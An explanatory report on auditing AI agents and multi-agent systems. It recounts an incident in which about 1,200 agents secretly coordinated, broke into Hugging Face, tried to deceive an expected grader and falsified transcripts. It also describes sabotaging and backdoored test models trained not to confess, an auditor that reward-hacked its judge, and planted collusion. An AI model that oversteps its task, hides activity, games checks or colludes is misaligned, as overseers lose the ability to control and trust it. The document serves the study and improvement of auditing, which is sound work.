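| B | 3 | 7 | 2 | 7 × 2 = 14 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If only one check is available, the program chooses B. A check there also covers A's output and protects both C and D. If A had gone three rounds without a check, its weight would be 12, and the benefits would be 36 for A, 30 for B and 17 for C, so the program would choose A. If more checks are available, it picks the best location, recalculates, and picks the next. In the final round, it always checks the agent that produces the final result. When the auditor finds a problem, the system discards the affected work and the agents redo it.

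The researchers instructed 20% of the agents to corrupt the team's work, for example with false claims or misleading evidence. They compared BRA-Audit with five other methods on coordination puzzles, logic questions and research proposals:

| | Coordination: score | Coordination: tokens | Logic: accuracy | Logic: tokens | Research: score | Research: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrupted agents | 0.816 | 26,700 | 0.920 | 5,355 | 0.897 | 23,000 |
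| Corrupted agents, no audit | 0.441 | 39,500 | 0.393 | 6,778 | 0.377 | 29,100 |
| BRA-Audit | 0.821 | 54,500 | 0.860 | 8,175 | 0.902 | 38,500 |
| PeerGuard | 0.836 | 65,800 | 0.887 | 10,136 | 0.908 | 47,300 |
| Multi-Agent Debate | 0.866 | 76,100 | 0.933 | 13,763 | 0.925 | 60,500 |

PeerGuard, in which agents inspect one another, and Multi-Agent Debate, in which they discuss their answers repeatedly, scored slightly higher than BRA-Audit, but BRA-Audit used 17% to 41% fewer tokens. The other three methods, AuditAgent, GuardAgent and TrinityGuard, did no better than BRA-Audit on any of the three overall scores.

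Most of the benefit came from having checks, regardless of where they were placed. On the logic questions, checking 40% of the candidate outputs at random raised accuracy from 0.393 to 0.820, and BRA-Audit's placement of the same number of checks raised it to 0.860, a difference of only six correct answers out of 150. The difference was larger in the research task, where random placement scored 0.821 and BRA-Audit scored 0.902.

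More checks also produced more false alarms. In teams without corrupted agents, checking 40% of outputs gave false-alarm rates of 4.7% on the logic questions and 6% on the research proposals. Checking all outputs raised these rates to 12% and 16%. Each false alarm makes agents repeat good work, so a smaller checking budget can also reduce unnecessary rework.

Teams of up to 16 agents recovered from the corruption about equally well, but a 16-agent team used 102,800 tokens on the coordination puzzles, compared with 18,900 for a team of four. These tests suit the method because the faults start with a few agents and spread. If every agent has learned the same bad behaviour in training, the number of outputs an agent can affect is little help in deciding where to look.

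### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Suppose A and B learn to approve each other's code without reading it. This saves time, and with a shared reward neither has a reason to object. The log records a review by a second agent before every submission, so the temporal rule is satisfied. The ledger contains a certificate for each review, and if certificates only have to show that a review took place, iCORE-Audit will accept them too.

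An engineer who suspected this could require a minimum reading time or specific comments on the code. But the agents might learn to wait and then write generic comments, and someone would have to notice that too. Tests with planted faults can measure how often an auditor notices such behaviour, but the iCORE-Audit experiments planted only faults that its ledger could already represent.

The main reason to use a language-model judge is that it could report faults outside the stated requirements. For example, it could notice that every review takes two seconds and contains the same sentence, even if nobody had told it to look for empty reviews. The comparisons above give little indication of how likely this is, because neither experiment let a judge report such faults. Alamdari and colleagues gave their judges a list of rules to check, and the judge in the iCORE-Audit tests had to choose the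 safest action from a list.

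## The Hugging Face incident: AI analysts read the records of 1,200 agents

In July and August 2026, three researchers used language models to investigate a large group of OpenAI agents that had exchanged messages, divided up work and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, and no rule had described this fault in advance. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the researchers' methods and findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

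### What the agents did

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through one specified weakness. Each agent had its own task and its own sandbox, a closed computing environment without direct internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

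The agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they had a general method for producing correct answers, but they were wary of submitting them. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected an automated grader to examine their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. For days, most of their joint effort went into trying to deceive this grader. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such grader, and cheating would have worked.

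About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about the grader. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Earlier signs

The attack took place during an evaluation, but OpenAI later found the same habits in training. On 12 May, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on the package server, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to add their own. OpenAI had set up the runs as separate tasks, but the agents could help one another through the shared server, so the runs had in effect become unplanned multi-agent training.

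Some of what the agents learned was ordinary reward hacking. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from past training and evaluation runs. In the runs that contributed to the research model, cheating became more common as training went on. In one of them, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, which hid a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, which rewards agents for working together. This is plausible, and training a comparable model without the tool would test it.

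People at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation that were using the server as a message board. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy use had brought the server down, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the evaluations two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at the time. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

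### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate, including how the agents collaborated, how they reasoned about the attack and whether they tried to conceal their actions.

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board, which had about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of some 5,900 files that agents had split to fit the board's length limit. OpenAI also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Many were several million tokens long. At the pace estimated earlier for Diplomacy games, a person would need 250 hours to read one transcript of five million tokens. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, software could process 1,300 transcripts of that length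 in about 16 minutes.

The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents often directed agents of their own. They estimate that this used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The investigators themselves read many of the messages and some passages from the transcripts, usually ones that an AI analyst had pointed out.

### How the analysts sorted the records

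Fixed text patterns could classify about 93% of the entries by type, because agents tended to begin a message with a word such as ASK, HOLD or RESULT. The patterns identified 37,597 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,327 questions and requests, and 3,854 messages that coordinated work.

Wijk and colleagues ran twelve sweeps of the transcripts, each to find a particular kind of behaviour. In each sweep, Sol read every transcript in pieces and listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, explaining the context of each and rating its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked up some of the surrounding transcripts and wrote a report for the investigators.

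| What Sol looked for | What it found | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in the attack | About 700 agents | Some may have taken part only briefly |
| Considering whether to alert a human | 10 cases, of which 3 to 6 were real | The rest were false alarms |
| Deceiving humans | A few fairly weak examples | It may have missed rare but serious ones |
| Interest in altering transcripts | At least 20% of agents | Looser criteria had given about 50% |
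| Deleting or editing messages | Some attempts, no successes | Agents probably gained the necessary access on 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board |

None of the agents that considered alerting a human did so. The Avalon-M1 agents had also largely stopped reporting wrongdoing by the end of training, but they still refused to take part in it. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, many after writing that it was outside their task.

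The difference between 20% and 50% in the fourth row shows how much the wording of a question can affect a percentage. The investigators think Sol applied the stricter criteria too narrowly, so the true figure is probably above 20%.

Messages were often too cryptic to classify by purpose on their own, so for each stretch of transcript, Sol picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. A program matched writers with readers to build a database similar to the cooperation graph in iCORE-Audit, but assembled after the event. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, used this context to assign each message to one of 56 lines of work.

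This classifier was the least reliable. It often confused plans to alter transcripts with plans to trick the grader directly, so the investigators merged the two categories. They had built it at the last minute and never checked exactly what context Terra received. The database contains about 110,000 messages, considerably more than the agents sent, partly because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post.

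### Putting events in order

To learn which agents influenced which, the investigators had to know the order of events. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, but agents sometimes saw the current time, for instance in a reply from a website. A program used these times as fixed points and spaced the entries between them evenly. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:10, with nine entries in between, the program dated the fifth entry to 10:05.

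The investigators tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and having the program estimate each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. However, known times tend to occur close together, which makes them easy to estimate. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were correct to within a few minutes.

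Most of these errors are too small to change the order of events hours apart. But an estimate may be off by hours near the start or end of a transcript, or where known times are sparse. Even a small error could reverse the order of discoveries that two agents made within the same minute. The investigators say a wrong date may explain one puzzling early case.

### A check that changed the investigation

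On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much of the agents' activity these covered, they drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI analyst look for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analyst could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them.

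The collection was clearly missing most of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300 agents. In a new sample of 100 messages, the analyst found the exact action behind 93. For nearly all the others it found the agent but not the action, and for one it found neither.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that their final set includes the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample of 100 messages supports this, because if 5% of the board's messages had come from agents outside the set, there would be only about a 4% chance of finding no more than one of them in the sample. The transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the activity, because some break off early and others lost stretches when a sandbox restarted. Agents also exchanged some files and messages outside the board.

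The check needs two separate records of the same events. With transcripts alone, nobody could have counted the agents that were missing.

### What the records showed together

On 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a larger budget joined, took over its notes and began to assign work to others. OpenAI redacted part of the second agent's name, so the investigators call it PHASEONE[big]. In its active periods, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. This share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack. These figures are rough because they compare assignments identified in two different ways.

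This agent's transcript alone shows it issuing instructions, but not how far they spread. Many recipients passed parts of their work on to other agents. The investigators traced these chains for 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received an assignment that originated with PHASEONE[big].

The agents also divided the work among themselves. They named an owner for each shared file or line of research, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then put its own copy in place. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and let them keep the task. At other times the system failed, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, received no reply and went ahead.

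Some agents hurt their own chances in order to help the others. One volunteered for a test that might shut it down permanently, announced the attempt and never reported back. The message board shows that another agent had urged it to run the test, and that others watched for its return and then warned everyone not to repeat it. An auditor who judged each agent separately would have recorded a crashed run, because the transcript ends at the test and looked like a technical fault or a clumsy mistake.

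Each agent had its own task, so a shared reward does not explain this cooperation. Many wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective". An AI analyst examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives. The investigators had no time to check these results carefully.

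The investigators discovered much of this structure late. They first thought "PHASEONE" was the name of a stage in a joint project, and learned only on the third visit that it referred to an agent. By the end of the second visit they had the whole message board but were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. According to Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, they understood several central points reasonably well only on the last day.

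Noticing that something was wrong would have been much easier than explaining it. More than half of the 1,300 transcripts came from agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a random sample of four would very probably have included one from an attacker. The difficulty was knowing which transcripts to collect. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, 2.3% of them were attackers, and a random sample from all the agents would have needed about 130 transcripts for a 95% chance of including one from an attacker.

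### When the analyst shares a model with the suspects

Wijk and colleagues call their AI analysts "often-unreliable". One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. Greenblatt and his colleagues checked the most important claims by hand as far as they could, but they expect that other errors remain.

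Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying.

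Copies of Sol had also taken part in the attack, which raises two concerns. The first is that an analyst might deliberately protect other copies of its model. The investigators noticed no lies, but they doubt they would have detected any, and they point out that reading so many records of agents colluding might encourage an analyst to collude. The second is that an analyst might sincerely find a justification convincing because it would have reasoned the same way. The pull-request case fits the second concern better, though a different model might have made the same mistake.

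Repeating the sweeps with another company's model would help to separate these possibilities. The investigators report no such comparison, and Terra, the other model they used, belongs to the same family as Sol. Hugging Face analysed its own logs with GLM 5.2, a model from another developer, after commercial services' safety filters blocked the material. The METR and Redwood team first ran into similar filters, which OpenAI switched off for the investigation.

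Another problem was that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. The investigators' first search for deception missed all of these changes. A later search specifically for them found 96 affected transcripts but missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. Every falsification they found was a small, obvious test. A thorough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript, but the investigators would then expect to have seen some intermediate attempts too.

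OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be true if they concern different runs or logs, but neither explains the discrepancy. The practical lesson for auditors is to keep a second record that the agents cannot access.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. The investigation did not cover the behaviour during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's safeguards and response. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The company could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

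Critics objected that three people with a narrow list of questions were not enough to investigate an incident of this size. Some refused to call the work independent because OpenAI controlled the data, could redact the text and will decide whether to invite the same people again. One critic argued that the agents had learned to coordinate before the period covered by the transcripts, and that the investigators should have withdrawn if they could not see the earlier records.

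Wijk and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They took no payment apart from the API credits, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced their decisions while drafting and editing, but they stand by their substantive claims. They also point out that OpenAI twice invited them back and supplied more data, which greatly improved the results.

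The objection about scope seems stronger than the one about redaction, because the investigators could say when a redaction mattered but had no comparable way to investigate how the behaviour arose. Almost all the evidence about training in this case therefore comes from OpenAI, which chose what to measure and publish.

### What monitoring might have caught

OpenAI states that the safeguards it uses for its products would have detected the incident. It had switched them off or left them out of the evaluation to measure the models' full abilities. One of these safeguards flags dangerous requests and answers about hacking, and OpenAI says it would have flagged the ExploitGym runs. That is probably true, but every ExploitGym task involves hacking, so the safeguard would also have flagged agents that did exactly what they were told.

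A more relevant safeguard is auto-review, in which a second model examines actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out. It can block them or ask a person. OpenAI applied it to some runs from the incident and reported, as a preliminary result, that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. A test on honest runs would also be needed to show how many false alarms it raises.

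OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its original level when they ran with the instructions and software used in its coding product. This is a preventive measure, but it would reduce the need for detection.

The company admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The alarm of 27 June led staff to an earlier message board, eleven days before the agents started the board they used in the attack. A better detector would have made little difference at that point, because the people who investigated the alarm decided to let the run continue.

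### An analysis without the agents' reasoning

Without help from OpenAI, outside researchers found another group of agents, which they believe was separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI agents and had left about 18,000 posts on public websites, mostly on a little-used German-language wiki. Most of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and OpenAI's page-reading tool often visited the same pages within minutes.

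The posts show that the agents had to answer a series of timed questions, usually five, and could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. Many agents had the same questions, so one that knew them beforehand could prepare its answers. From 16 June the agents shared questions and answers on a large scale, making around 13,000 edits in a week. They also exchanged ways to get around their restrictions. The activity fell sharply on 22 June, a day after visits to the wiki from addresses registered to OpenAI.

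The researchers did not have the agents' reasoning or instructions, so their account of the agents' motives is only a best guess. They could not tell whether the agents were being evaluated or trained. The difference matters because, in training, higher scores from shared answers would have reinforced the habit of sharing them. The number of agents is also uncertain. The posts contain more than 3,700 names, but the agents chose these themselves, and one agent could have used several.

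The experience at OpenAI suggests how much such an analysis can miss. When the METR and Redwood team had the complete message board but only a minority of the transcripts, they did not recognise the agent that was assigning much of the work. The wiki analysis is easier to check, because anyone can download the posts and challenge its conclusions, whereas access to the Hugging Face transcripts requires OpenAI's permission.

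## How well auditors find faults that were planted

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident found 96 transcripts that agents had partly falsified. They knew their search had missed at least one case, but had no way to count any others. General Reasoning made 305 fixes to the Avalon-M1 environments and likewise could not count the faults it had missed. Expert ratings like those in the Diplomacy study cannot be used to count misses, because experts can only rate faults that an auditor has mentioned. To count misses, researchers have to know which faults are present, and the most direct way to know is to plant them.

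### Detection rate, false alarms and coverage

Suppose researchers train 20 pairs of warehouse robots, 12 with a planted fault and 8 without. Two auditors examine all the pairs without knowing which are faulty or what the faults are:

| | Auditor X | Auditor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that shuttle crates in and out (5) | Finds 5 | Finds 2 |
| Pairs that drive through a gap in a shelf (5) | Finds 5 | Finds 2 |
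| Pair that blocks an aisle (1) | Finds 0 | Finds 1 |
| Pair with an idle robot (1) | Finds 0 | Finds 1 |
| Sound pairs (8) | Reports 2 as faulty | Reports 4 as faulty |
| Detection rate | 10/12 = 83% | 6/12 = 50% |
| False alarm rate | 2/8 = 25% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Coverage | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of planted faults that the auditor finds. The false alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases that the auditor reports as faulty. Coverage is the share of fault types that the auditor finds at least once.

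An engineer deciding which pairs to deploy would prefer X. An engineer who wants to repair the training setup needs only one example of each fault, and would prefer Y despite the extra false alarms. An auditor that reported every pair would have a detection rate of 100%, so a test with no fault-free pairs can give a careless auditor a high score.

### Anthropic's three auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described three language-model agents that audit other language models. It tested them with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a known problem and auditors try to find it. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can run an agent repeatedly from the same starting state to measure whether a particular tool improves its results.

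Anthropic's investigator agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. It had to find a goal that the model had learned to keep secret, and succeeded in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden goal in the original game. Anthropic used this game while developing the agent, so its success rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

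The evaluation agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Such tests are useful once someone suspects a behaviour, but the 88% figure does not measure how well the agent finds unknown faults.

The red-teaming agent runs a more open-ended search, holding hundreds of conversations with a model to provoke worrying behaviour. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person has to review the many suspicious transcripts it produces, so the detection rate partly depends on the reviewer.

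### Finding three saboteurs among five models

A later Anthropic experiment included models with no planted fault, so it could also reveal false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. A human auditor received reports on the three saboteurs and two models with no planted fault, without knowing which was which.

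An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. The human auditor then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve this once in 32 attempts on average. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three sabotaging models and below 50% for the other two.

The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually scored the individual transcripts correctly, but it lost the evidence when it combined them. In an invented example, 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest score 3, so the average is about 3.06, barely above 3. The human auditor found the saboteurs by opening the transcripts with the highest scores.

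The sound models in this test also behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish. Treutlein and colleagues report that the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the public version of Sonnet 4.5. That result may not carry over to auditing a training run, where agents can have many minor faults alongside one serious one.

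### How AuditBench hides a behaviour

Two or three trained models are too few to compare auditing tools reliably. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

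The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, when then asked about the behaviour, models that had learned it from conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those that had learned it from documents confessed on 51%. A second stage of training taught the models not to confess. In one version, they only imitated answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. In the other, training also penalised confessions, which reduced the rates to about 1% and 2%. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of training models not to confess gives four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all.

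The investigating agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model and change its instructions. In each run it writes 25,000 tokens of its own and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run succeeds if a language-model judge decides any guess is correct. The agent ran 16 times on every model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
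|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion: the model continues a text outside the chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes what a user might say next | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling: the agent writes the opening words of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| Raw text completion with a helper model that writes many varied inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling with the same kind of helper | 53.2% |
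| Prefilling with the same kind of helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The agent can make up to ten guesses about each model, and wrong guesses don't lower its score as long as one is right. Every model in the collection has a planted behaviour, so these results can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate. An engineer who used the agent on an unknown model would get up to ten suspicions and have to work out which of them, if any, was true.

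### When good evidence does not help

Some tools produced clear evidence when tested separately but did not improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

The agent may hardly use the tool. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The helper model solved much of this problem by generating varied inputs automatically, so the agent no longer had to think of them.

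A tool can also distract agents from better approaches. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries were better at finding models that defer to users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them) but worse at finding models with strong views on animal welfare (37 of 64, compared with 60). Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have.

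Finally, the agent may see the evidence but draw the wrong conclusion. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder correctly showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Another model became increasingly cheerful during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

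The same kind of tool worked well on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Auditors found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when they also had features from the sparse autoencoder. Here the features showed the topic, and a few questions about AI policy were enough to confirm the suspicion.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger agent might make better use of all these tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the advantage of helpers to shrink as agents improve.

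### PROBE: many violations, few kinds

Researchers can train an auditor by reinforcement learning instead of giving it better tools. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to pose as a customer of a flight-booking assistant and provoke it into breaking its company's rules. The 20 rules included quoting prices only in dollars and asking for confirmation before changing a booking. Checkers examined the complete record, including actions the auditor could not see.

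The researchers left the assistant unchanged instead of planting violations, and relied on the checkers to recognise any that occurred. Coverage is therefore the share of the 20 rules that the assistant broke at least once. An auditor might be unable to reach 100%, because the assistant may never break some of the rules.

The auditor received a reward equal to a violation's severity the first time it occurred in an episode, half that the second time, and nothing afterwards. Breaking a rule of severity 2 six times would therefore earn 2 + 1 = 3 points, compared with 12 if every repeat counted in full. The final version also rewarded realistic customer behaviour, progress towards actions such as booking, and violations that the auditor had seldom found before.

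| Auditor | Violations per 100 episodes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random customer scenarios | 28 | 5% |
| Larger language model without training | 620 | 35% |
| Variant with reduced credit for repeats | 1,914 | 55% |
| Final version, same training method | 1,176 | 60% |

The variant that found 1,914 violations averaged about 19 per episode, but it exposed only 11 of the 20 rules. Three rules accounted for 78% of the violations: mentioning premium options, suggesting a return flight and asking for confirmation. The assistant can break these in almost any reply. Reducing the credit for repeats did not prevent this, probably because the count restarted with each episode, so the auditor could earn full credit for the same easy violations again.

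The remaining rules mostly concern actions that the assistant seldom took. While the final version was auditing it, the assistant searched for flights 461 times but held a seat only six times and made three bookings. In one conversation, the auditor kept asking for eight seats, but the assistant never tried to book them, so the rule on group size was never tested.

Many of the reported violations were also false. A language model judged four of the rules, including the three easy ones. When two of the researchers checked 208 of its decisions, they agreed with each other almost perfectly but with the judge only 39.6% of the time. The judge's precision was at most 65% on each of the three easy rules. If that error rate also applied to the variant with 1,914 hits, at least 500 of those hits were not violations.

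The auditor itself learned a reward hack that exploited this. During training, its supposed violations of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed program confirmed none of them. When the researchers replaced the judge with fixed programs, the best coverage fell from 60% to 55%.

The auditor trained with reinforcement learning still covered more rules than the larger untrained one, whose coverage stayed at 35%. But a language model that played a cooperative customer reached 60%, one rule more than the trained auditor, because it completed bookings. A difference of one rule may be luck, since the researchers evaluated only one trained copy of each auditor. Even so, the result suggests that an auditor looking for deep faults has to be good at the ordinary task as well as at causing trouble.

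### Reaching a fault and recognising it

PROBE's auditor only had to cause a violation, because the checkers recognised it. An auditor without such checkers must also recognise the violation itself. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, measured these two abilities separately in simulated worlds with planted faults, such as walls that an agent can walk through. Like the gap in the warehouse shelf, such a fault could lead agents to learn behaviour that would fail in reality.

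*WorldAuditBench* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 213 tasks with one fault each. Jiang and colleagues made the faults by hand, and at least two people who had not built the task confirmed that each fault could be found. An auditor may take up to 40 actions and receives a hint about the type of fault.

One fault is a lantern that turns blue while nobody is looking. To report it, an auditor has to bring the lantern into view, look away and back, and notice that the colour has changed. The chance of success is

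P(success) = P(in view) × P(triggered, if in view) × P(recognised, if triggered)

The researchers trained a small model on successful audits by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a much larger one, and compared the two:

| | Small trained model | Gemini 4 Argon | Six small models, reviewed by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults brought into view | 72.3% | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| Faults triggered | 65.7% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
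| Recognised, of those triggered | 19.0% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| Tasks solved | 15.7% | 54.9% | 55.9% |
| Cost per task | $0.03 | $3.22 | $0.69 |

The small model triggered about three quarters as many faults as Gemini 4 Argon, but the share of triggered faults it recognised was less than a third of Gemini 4 Argon's. To trigger a fault, an auditor has to move around the world and try suitable actions, which the small model learned to do fairly well from examples. To recognise one, it has to know how the world should look, which being able to move around does not teach it, and compare this with what the camera recorded, sometimes several steps earlier.

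The two abilities can therefore come from different models. In the last column, six small models explored the same world and Gemini 4 Argon reviewed their recordings without acting in it. This arrangement solved as many tasks as Gemini 4 Argon exploring alone, at about a fifth of the cost. The reviewer found 50 of the 132 faults that none of the six explorers had reported. A similar division of work might suit multi-agent training, where cheap programs could collect unusual episodes and a stronger model could read them.

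Adding explorers helped less than it would have if each triggered faults independently. With an independent 65.7% chance each of triggering a fault, six explorers would together trigger 99.8% of all faults (1 − 0.343⁶), but they triggered 88.3%. Some faults are presumably hard for every copy of the model to trigger, so adding copies of one auditor cannot fully replace using a different kind of auditor.

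Whether a missed fault counts as unreached or unrecognised also depends on how reaching it is measured. Yang and colleagues used the auditor's position and movements to decide whether it had triggered a fault. In the earlier WorldAuditBench study, another large model, GPT-6 Astra, appeared from its positions to have seen 91.1% of the faults, but people who watched its recordings judged that only 68.1% had been properly visible. Some faults that auditors seemed to see but not recognise may therefore not have been clearly visible to them.

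People solved 83.4% of the tasks, with up to ten minutes for each. They received the same hint as the models. In one group of 126 tasks, a Gemini model's success rate fell from 31.0% to 15.9% when Jiang and colleagues removed the hint. When a world had several faults, the model often found one and missed the rest. It found both faults in only 3 of 42 runs with two faults, and all three in 2 of 42 runs with three. An auditor of a new training environment usually has no hint and does not know how many faults to look for.

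### Faults planted between agents

All of these tests concern single models or simulated environments, and none measures how well an auditor finds a fault that exists only in what several agents do together. The tests of iCORE-Audit and BRA-Audit used teams, but the researchers disturbed the work directly or told some agents to corrupt it.

A few benchmarks come closer by planting collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) describes committees of four language-model agents that vote between two options. The researchers secretly tell a random subset of the agents to steer the vote towards an assigned option, then try to detect this from the agents' internal activity. Agents told to collude may not do so, so a language-model judge reads the discussion, and a separate check tests whether the colluders all voted for the assigned option.

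Such a group can be too easy to detect if the colluders differ from the other agents in some irrelevant way. For example, a detector might react to any agent with extra instructions. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) presents a benchmark that also includes several kinds of agents that resemble colluders but do not collude. The groups have three to eight members, and collusion starts in the first, second or third round. Until then, a colluder has the same information as an honest agent, so any earlier alarm is false.

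*Colosseum* (2026) argues that an audit of collusion has to examine messages and actions together and estimate what would have happened if a group of agents had acted differently. Suppose a team scores 6 points, but would have scored 10 if two of its members had both acted honestly. Together they reduced the score by 4 points, even if a change by either one alone would have made no difference. The framework avoids long tasks and learning effects so that it can attribute such losses to the colluding group, but this excludes faults that develop during training.

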